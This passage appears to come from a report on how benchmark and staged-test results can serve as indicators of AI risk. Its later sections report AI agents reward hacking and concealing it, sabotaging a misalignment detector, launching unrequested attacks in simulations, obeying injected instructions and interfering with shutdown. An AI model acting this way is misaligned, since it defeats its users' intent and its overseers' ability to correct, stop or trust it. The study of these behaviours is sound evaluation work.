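AISI's results also show a limit of training compute as an indicator. Models got further through The Last Ones when AISI let them process more tokens during the attack, and they were still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget it tried. A threshold based only on training compute doesn't account for this gain, because training compute doesn't depend on how long a model works on a problem.

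The simulated network was also an easy target, because no staff were defending it and a model lost nothing by setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The formula for expected harm includes both what a model could attempt and the chance that somebody catches it, and the test measures only the first.

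### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

The model carries out every step of the network attack itself, but in biology a person still has to do the work by hand, and good advice may not be enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference AI advice makes. Frontier models already did better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so many people expected them to help novices a great deal.

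Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

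The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

The numbers are too small to prove that the models were no help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the results are compatible with a true success rate of about 1.6% to 17% for AI users.

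The interval is wide because only nine people finished. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts were far too high, but both implied that AI would roughly double the success rate, and a doubling is inside the interval. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

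The trial does count against very large effects. A fivefold increase, for example, is well outside the interval.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that stage. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this pooled analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

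Such strong test scores may have led to so little partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. Experts can ignore a bad suggestion and ask a better question. Some of the skill is also physical, such as keeping samples free of contamination, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

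Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may give better advice. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to find a laboratory, buy materials and combine the tasks into one project, which the participants did not have to do. The trial is also weak evidence about people with biological training, who may get more out of the same model. For novices in 2025, a model's high score on a written biology test was a poor guide to what they could achieve with its help.

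Scores on hacking tests probably predict harm better than scores on biology tests, because an AI agent can carry out a hack itself, while a novice following its biology advice still has to do the lab work. This is a reason for insurers not to weight the two equally.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Developers present some benchmarks as evidence of safety, and Ren and colleagues built their capability score to test whether those benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for the problem that if a benchmark mostly measures capability, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

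They combined each model's results on the 12 tests into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the difference between models as possible. Among models trained to chat, it accounted for about 71% of the differences. They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on a safety benchmark, scored so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

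| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | People would prefer the model's answers | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists prompts designed to get around its refusals | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | The model does not fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −0.37 |
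| Sycophancy | The model does not simply agree with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | The model lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks examined tracked capability closely. The table also shows why "alignment" needs a more precise label. MT-Bench tests alignment in the sense of whether people like a model's answers, and people like answers from capable models. Sycophancy is also a failure of alignment, but it got worse as capability rose. Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, improved with capability, and this difference may exist because knowing what is right is not the same as acting on it.

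A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models do repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But treating the benchmark as separate evidence is a mistake. An auditor who marked a model down for high capability and up for a high ETHICS score would be counting much the same property twice, in opposite directions.

The figures in the table come from models of 2024 and earlier, but later studies found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested 53 models and found that their rankings on BBQ's accuracy score, which is supposed to measure bias, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. This is probably because some BBQ questions state the answer in the text. If a story says that Maria repaired the engine while Tom watched, a model with good reading comprehension will name Maria, whatever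 stereotypes it has learned. Developers often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model.

The same study found that benchmarks of supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with one another as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability did. This gives some support to using a single capability score, because the separate labels add little information.

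Whether a benchmark tracks capability can also depend on how testers score it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared models' scores on R-Judge, the test of spotting unsafe behaviour in agents' records, with their scores on MMLU. For the same models and answers, the correlation was 0.71 when the R-Judge score averaged success on unsafe and safe records, but 0.16 when it counted only how many safe records a model correctly identified.

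That study also shows how a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed to carry out more of the harmful tasks in another test, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew other groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It finds that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general progress would predict. A model's general capability is therefore a weak indicator of what it will refuse to do, though a reasonable one of what it could do.

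### Why language models guess

TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats other people's mistakes. Hallucination also includes false statements that the model makes up, which can happen even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains these errors in two stages, one for each phase of training.

In the first phase, pretraining, a developer trains the model to imitate an enormous body of text. The paper's central argument is that producing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half false. The model can sort the pile, because training has given every statement a probability: accept the statements whose probability is above a certain cutoff, and reject the rest. If this method accepts many false statements, the model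 must give those statements a substantial probability, so it will also produce them when it writes. In symbols:

Rate of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and it is usually small after pretraining. The middle term is small for questions with many possible wrong answers, such as a person's birthday, which has 364. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no pattern to infer it from, so it sorts true dates from false ones about as well as a coin toss, with an error near 50%. Doubling that gives 100%, so if the model names a date, it will almost always be wrong.

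The paper estimates how many facts of this kind there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen exactly once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about a fifth, because the species seen once indicate how many she has yet to see. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays overall wrong. It will rarely be wrong about Einstein's, which appears many times.

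Other errors come from a weak model rather than a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A more capable model can avoid this kind of mistake, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

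The argument doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to anything else would never hallucinate. Pretraining produces a model that guesses, but post-training, the phase that follows, could in principle teach it to stop.

Kalai and colleagues blame the failure to do so on how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a model with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing, as a student does in an exam with no penalty for mistakes. The paper examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

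The paper's mathematics is sound given its assumptions, but its explanation for why hallucination persists is less certain. The paper shows that benchmark scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't report an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and models then hallucinated less. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which, like other developers, decides what to reward in training regardless of what public benchmarks reward.

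### A scoring rule that makes honesty pay

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then has this expected score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

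The result is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The expected score falls to 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points at 70% confidence, so the model should abstain.

The threshold can reflect how serious a mistake would be. In a pub quiz, t = 0.5 might be sensible, which gives a penalty of 1. For the dose of a dangerous drug, someone might choose t = 0.99, which gives a penalty of 99. Kalai and colleagues accept that nobody could tailor the penalty to every real use, but argue that even an arbitrary threshold works as long as the instructions state it.

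Two hypothetical models, each given 100 questions, illustrate how much the scoring matters. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B answers 60, getting 55 right and 5 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| False answers per 100 questions | 40 | 5 |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 40% | 8% |
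| False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 11% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 20 | 50 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −60 | 40 |

Model A is better on accuracy alone, and a developer who wanted to top a ranking would release it, but Model B is better on every other measure. The two models tie when a wrong answer loses one seventh of a point, which corresponds to a required confidence of only 12.5%, and any larger penalty puts Model B ahead. A user would have to be almost indifferent to false answers to prefer Model A.

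The table contains three different "hallucination rates", which are useful for different purposes. The number of false answers per 100 questions matters most to someone who reads every answer without checking any. To decide how far to trust an answer the model has just given, a reader needs the share of answers that are false.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses the third rate, false answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. It defines hallucination as how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it can't answer correctly. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, also penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. An AI system generated the benchmark's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. They cover business, health, law, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences.

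Models taking AA-Omniscience are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, as a sample question in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows. But the sample doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so a model can't work out how sure it needs to be before answering. Kalai and colleagues would also object that a separate hallucination benchmark has little influence while most leading benchmarks still reward guessing. They want a penalty for wrong answers added to those benchmarks instead.

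AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without searching the web. Many products let models search, and several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues found that this reduces hallucination. A high hallucination rate on the benchmark may therefore overstate how often a product with a good search tool hallucinates, although models are still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

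### Whether more capable models hallucinate less

More capable models usually contain more knowledge, so they have fewer occasions to guess. But a model's knowledge can improve while its rate of guessing when it lacks the answer gets worse, or the reverse.

Whether a newer model hallucinates more or less than an older one can depend on the measure. Suppose the older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 24 incorrectly, and abstains on 36, while the newer one answers 80 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and abstains on 2. The newer model gives a quarter fewer false answers. But AA-Omniscience defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right, including those it abstained on. That rate more than doubles, from 40% (24 of 60) to 90% (18 of 20).

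Ren and colleagues found a similar split in real models in 2024. Scores on TruthfulQA rose with capability, but the test counts right answers and does not allow for "I don't know". The researchers also measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Among chat models, the correlation between calibration and accuracy was only 0.20, so more accurate models were barely better at judging when they might be wrong. Calibration was also worse in chat models than in base models, which fits the argument that guessing survives, or even grows, in the later phase of training.

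The Brier score, another common measure, gave the opposite impression, with a correlation of 0.96. It combines calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve its score just by knowing more. A developer who reported only the Brier score could claim that its model had become better at recognising its limits when the model had mostly learned more facts.

The 2024 evidence therefore supports only the claim that, on a fixed set of questions, more capable models tended to give fewer false answers but were not much better at declining to answer when they would otherwise be wrong. It can't show how large either effect is in 2026 models, and it doesn't cover how users respond to better models. If people trust a better model with harder questions, as the company in the earlier example trusted a better payment agent with larger contracts, false answers could become more frequent and more harmful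 even though the model improved.

### What a benchmark score can support

Benchmarks compare models under the same conditions, which case reports and surveys cannot do. They are also practical to repeat with every new version of a model, which matters because the newer version of Mythos Preview could do things that the earlier one could not. But a score depends on the test used, and three problems can weaken its link to risk.

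One is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. The model may then repeat memorised answers, which can make it look more dangerous than it is on a test of hacking puzzles, or safer than it is on a truthfulness quiz. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping questions secret or replacing them regularly, and AA-Omniscience's automatic question generator makes replacement fairly easy. Laboratory trials are much less exposed because they test physical tasks, such as growing cells, that can't be completed just by repeating a memorised answer.

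Tests can also contain ordinary mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that several of the most cited benchmarks for agents needed substantial corrections after independent researchers checked them. The paper presents this as a sign that the field is learning to correct itself, but the earlier scores still misled anyone who relied on them.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. AISI has only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could still estimate a time horizon only because it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the success rates were too high for any estimate. A saturated test can show that a model has a skill, but not how far the skill extends beyond the test. A regulator who saw two perfect scores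 could wrongly conclude that the models were equally dangerous.

A low score can also mislead, because it may only reflect a tight token limit or a lack of effort by the testers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities, proposes that researchers always report which version of a model they tested and how they drew out its abilities. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result came from a weak model, an old one or a half-hearted test.

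It is harder to test whether a model's skill leads to harm, because that also depends on people and defences outside the model. AISI plans to add monitoring and active defenders to its simulated networks, which would bring the test closer to a real attack. Hong and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by studying people working in a laboratory instead of models answering questions, but their trial took eight weeks and still produced only nine successes. Hallucination tests are even further from measuring harm, because they record only the false statements. Lawyers have filed citations to cases that an AI system made up. A benchmark could have predicted that the system would invent some cases, but not that the lawyers would fail to look them up.

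## Staged tests of models: alignment and controllability

Staged tests measure a model's propensities, meaning what it would do on its own initiative, while tests of hacking or biology measure what it can do when someone makes it try. A company needs to know both before it gives an agent access to its files. In a staged test, testers put a model in a constructed situation, give it a task and a chance to misbehave, and count how often it acts against its instructions or some set of values. Most published results concern alignment, and a smaller number concern controllability, usually whether a model lets people shut it down.

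### How a staged test works

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a photograph and asks it to work out the location from visual clues. The photograph's hidden data mention another file, which holds the correct coordinates. The agent cheats if it tries to read that file, even if the attempt fails, but not if it only notices the mention, since anyone looking through the folder might.

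The benchmark's other tasks have the same structure. Each assignment creates an expectation of honest work, a planted clue points to a shortcut, and the researchers define in advance which action counts as cheating. They mostly leave the expectation unstated, as an employer would when setting a writing exercise at a job interview. An explicit ban would turn the task into a test of whether the model follows instructions, and would hint that someone was checking.

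Leaving the rule unstated makes the results harder to interpret. Reading an existing proof is sensible if the user wants a problem solved, but it is cheating if the user wants to find out whether the agent can solve it alone. Small changes in wording can change which of these the agent thinks the user wants. In one chess test, another researcher asked agents to beat the best current chess programs. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

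Testers also have to decide from the record of each run whether the agent cheated, and there are often too many records for people to read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked automated methods against human review on programming tasks and found that a language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Verdicts on borderline cases still depend on how the testers define cheating.

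A staged test measures how often a model misbehaves when given an opportunity, but most real tasks may offer none. Suppose an agent does 100,000 tasks and one in 1,000 contains a tempting shortcut. An agent that takes 60% of its opportunities would cheat about 60 times, and one that takes 1% would cheat about once. The test provides an estimate of that percentage, but the company has to find out for itself how often opportunities arise.

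### Intent, rules and values

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to raise the café's online rating, and the agent writes 50 fake reviews. This may be what the owner wanted, but it probably breaks the model developer's rules, and it wrongs customers who rely on the reviews. Testers who report a result about "alignment" therefore need to say whose wishes they used as the standard.

Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They point out that this can leave users with less control, because the system may refuse their requests. A regulator worried about misuse would welcome such refusals, but a hospital would consider it a fault if its agent refused a legitimate request about drug doses.

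The cheating tests mostly concern the user's intent, since an agent that copies an answer defeats the purpose of the exercise. Human values are harder to test because no single person has written them down. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes one attempt, a benchmark of "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on it. People disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, so the score depends partly on the testers' definition.

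In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and compared their views with its published rules. Their views broadly agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. The survey measured whether people agreed with the rules, but a model may still break them.

Even a large survey doesn't settle whose values should count. Suppose 600 of 1,000 respondents live in a country where 80% want a model to criticise religious leaders on request, and 400 live in a country where only 20% do. Overall, 56% are in favour, but a model that followed this majority would go against the wishes of 80% of the second country. With 500 respondents from each country, the result would be a tie. Anyone who uses a values score as a risk indicator therefore also accepts the survey's choice of respondents.

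### How often agents cheat

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark, which compares 20 models using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

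Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and four models with published weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%.

The order of the top models is uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

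CheatBench provides a check because Phan and colleagues built it separately and tested some of the same models. Its overall score is the average of the scores for ten task categories. Nine measure how often an agent tries to cheat, and the tenth measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion.

| Model | Gray Swan, reward hacking | CheatBench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
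| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Opus 5.5 has a far lower rate than the other two models on both tests, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. Which of the other two does worse depends on the test, and the rates on CheatBench are higher for all three models. Opus 5.5 would meet a threshold such as "no more than 10%" on one test and miss it on the other. The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same test than as measures of absolute risk.

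An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories but cheated in 62% of runs on mathematical research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cheated in every office-work run and in none of the software tasks. The overall 72% would therefore mislead both a consultancy and a software company, which would need different figures for the same model.

Telling an agent not to cheat makes cheating less common but does not reliably prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Agents cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% with the strictest, which listed banned behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more under the strictest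 instructions, but each model had only 23 runs per version, so one extra instance of cheating raises its rate by more than four percentage points, and chance could explain some of these increases.

Phan and colleagues also found that explicit reminders can greatly reduce cheating but do not reliably prevent it, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes a similar case in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Reward hacking rose from 80% to 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Employers who rely on an instruction as a safeguard should test it on the particular model they use.

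Cheating also distorts the capability scores that regulators rely on. In the Dreadnode experiment, agents passed 41.5% of the exercises under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark found far less cheating, with one reporting it in 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1% in the new study. Part of the gap may come from how cheating is defined, since *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts and internet searches that merely name the exercise.

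Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it afterwards. Evaluators therefore need to read the records rather than rely on asking the models.

### Whether cheating is a sign of something worse

Cheating on a harmless task, such as a geography contest, may matter to an insurer mainly if models that do it are also more likely to deceive people or damage systems. NIST, the US standards institute, traces this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, to training that rewards a model for completing tasks. If a model carries the tendency over to other situations, its cheating rate could indicate a broader problem.

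An Anthropic experiment from 2025 supports this possibility. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and hide them from users, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting misalignment, it deliberately wrote a weak version.

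Further training removed the problem in ordinary chats but not in programming work, so a tester who only chatted with the model would have missed it. This is a strong reason to test an agent in the kind of work it will do.

The researchers also found that the wording of the training instructions changed what the model learned. When the instructions permitted cheating, the model still cheated but developed much less of the other misbehaviour. Strict warnings made that misbehaviour more common. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with breaking rules in general.

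On this account, the same cheating rate could be a bad sign in one model and fairly harmless in another, depending on how the developer trained them. The experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but not how often this happens in commercial models, because the researchers supplied the hints that started the cheating. A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to run further tests, such as audits for hidden objectives, but not enough to establish that a model is dangerous.

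### Serious actions that nobody requested

In September 2026, AISI published results from a direct test for more serious behaviour. Agents in a simulation had a legitimate assignment and the means to attack targets outside that assignment. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks put nothing outside the simulation at risk. AISI ran the test without the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block cyber misuse, so the figures describe the model itself rather than the product customers receive.

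AISI has also tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on the live internet and counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. In one case, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

All 19 actions took place in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be roughly 4% to 14%. Some runs included several of these actions, which suggests that an agent that has taken one is more likely to take another in the same run. A monitor that stopped the agent at its first violation could therefore prevent more than one harmful action.

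These tests used real websites and people, so they are closer to real use than a simulation is. They are also harder to repeat, because websites change from week to week. Testers have to limit what the agents can do, since a mistake could hurt somebody.

OpenAI's own results point in the opposite direction from AISI's simulation. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

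Both results could be correct. OpenAI's comes from ordinary work, in which few tasks may offer a chance to do anything serious, while AISI built situations that did. A model can behave better than its predecessor on most tasks but worse when it has a powerful tool and a reason to use it. OpenAI's figure is probably more relevant to a company that wants help with routine programming, and AISI's to an insurer concerned about rare, expensive incidents. AISI's figure also comes from an organisation that doesn't sell the model.

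In at least one case, a developer seems to have withheld a model it could have sold because of the propensities it showed in such tests. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The decision can't show that the tests predicted harm, because the model never reached the public. If developers always withhold the models that fail, nobody will learn how many of them would have caused damage.

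### Whether propensity rises with capability

Some results suggest that more capable models misbehave more. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than later ones, even when they found an opportunity. This condition matters because a weak model may behave well only because it never notices the shortcut. If the pattern always held, a regulator could save effort by measuring capability alone.

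AISI's simulation also shows more misbehaviour in the newer model, but it counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models attempted attacks in 40% of runs, and the newer one succeeded in 73% of its attempts and the older one in 16%. They would then complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, almost exactly what AISI observed, despite being equally willing. The rate of completed attacks is still useful for estimating harm, but it doesn't show whether the newer model is more willing to attack.

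Results from late 2026 count against a simple upward trend. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Every Gemini 4 model tested cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models in the comparison, had the lowest rate. Developers can apparently reduce this kind of cheating while they improve a model, at least on familiar types of test.

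Evaluators therefore need to measure propensity separately. It can rise or fall from one model version to the next, so a result for an old version is weak evidence about a new one.

### Who directs the agent

An agent that follows instructions well can still follow instructions from the wrong person. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads while working. If the agent obeys them, a stranger has taken control of it from its user, even though the model has no goals that conflict with the user's.

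Gray Swan measured how often such attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. According to iAfrica, a technology news site, two Gemini 4 models had the lowest success rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model with published weights, had the highest, at 94.3%. Google's models did better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on this test but worse on reward hacking, so no single ranking of models by "alignment" would reflect both results.

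These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. A result of 94.3% corresponds to a *p* of about 17%, and 2.3% to a *p* of about 0.16%. A vendor could therefore honestly say that the weakest model resists 83% of attacks, even though an attacker who can send 15 messages would get through about 94% of the time.

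### Tests of shutdown

Controllability includes the ability to stop a system. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, tested this in 2025 by giving models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down if the model requested the next problem. Palisade instructed the model to allow the shutdown. In the first published results, with 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 runs, its o3 in seven and its o4-mini in one.

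Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed that the model interfered with the shutdown because its instructions conflicted. It had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Their explanation is simpler than the one many readers drew from the original result, that AI systems want to survive.

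Palisade replied with a larger study of 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. It confirmed that clear wording matters a great deal, but some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to, in one condition 97% of the time. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message. This is a practical concern because operators normally put their rules there.

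The objection weakens the claim about motives more than the claim about control. A model that interferes with shutdown because it gives too much weight to finishing its task is still hard to stop, even if it has no wish to survive. Real instructions are often as ambiguous as the ones in the first experiment, and a factory worker who switches off a machine shouldn't have to explain that the switch takes priority over the production target. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the agent no access to the mechanism that stops it, so the shutdown result indicates risk mainly in deployments where the agent has that access.

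All the models in these experiments date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about those on sale at the end of 2026. The rate depends heavily on the wording and position of the instruction, and this result is more lasting. A buyer can check it by testing a new agent with the exact instructions the company plans to use.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed two other studies of self-preservation, from 2024 and 2025, and found similar weaknesses. One put 16 models in a staged crisis where a harmful action was the only way to preserve their goals. This may have tested problem-solving more than self-preservation, and the models sometimes justified the action by its value to the organisation rather than to themselves. In the other study, misbehaviour fell substantially when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. Neither study looked for slower methods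 of self-preservation, such as gathering resources or hiding abilities long before anyone tries to shut the system down.

Obedience is also an incomplete measure of control. Uuk and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who distinguishes between a system that follows orders literally, one that interprets what people mean, and one that acts on what it predicts they would approve of. The first is dangerous because people rarely state every condition. With the second, developers give up some predictability in exchange for common sense. The third may act without waiting for orders. A shutdown test checks only one order, so a model could pass it every time and still regularly misjudge what its users want in other tasks.

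### Correcting or withdrawing a model

People can also keep control of a system by changing it or taking it out of use. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can return every customer to the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, withdrawing an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users excessively. Some of the harm had already happened, but it stopped growing after the withdrawal.

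A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the file from its own website and release a better version, but it can't delete other people's copies or force them to update. If the model has a fault, each company that runs a copy has to hear about it, decide that it matters and install the correction. Someone who uses the model for crime has no reason to install it.

Suppose testers discover a serious fault in a model that 1,000 organisations use. If the developer hosts the model, it can protect all of them the same day with one decision. If the organisations run their own copies and 90% replace them within a month, 100 will still be using the faulty version. In the formula for expected harm, the release method changes the loss per failure and the number of tasks exposed to the fault, even if the model behaves identically in both cases.

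Publishing a model's weights gives users one form of control that a hosted service lacks. A hospital with its own copy can keep a version that it has tested, and no supplier can change or remove it without warning. However, the developer and regulators lose the ability to correct everyone's copy at once. Anyone who scores a model's controllability should therefore say who has the control.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argues that companies hosting a published model themselves need it to be reasonably aligned by default, because they cannot count on a developer's outside safeguards. The four published models in the reward-hacking comparison cheated more than the best hosted models but less than two of the worst. Four models are too few to show that published models generally behave worse. However, published models certainly cannot be recalled, and an auditor can establish this without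 running a test.

### What a clean result can prove

A model that passes every run may still fail sometimes, because a small sample can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a true failure rate of 3% therefore has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of passing all of 100 runs.

Statisticians use this calculation to derive the rule of three. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The limit is about 3% for 100 runs, 0.3% for 1,000 and 0.1% for 3,000.

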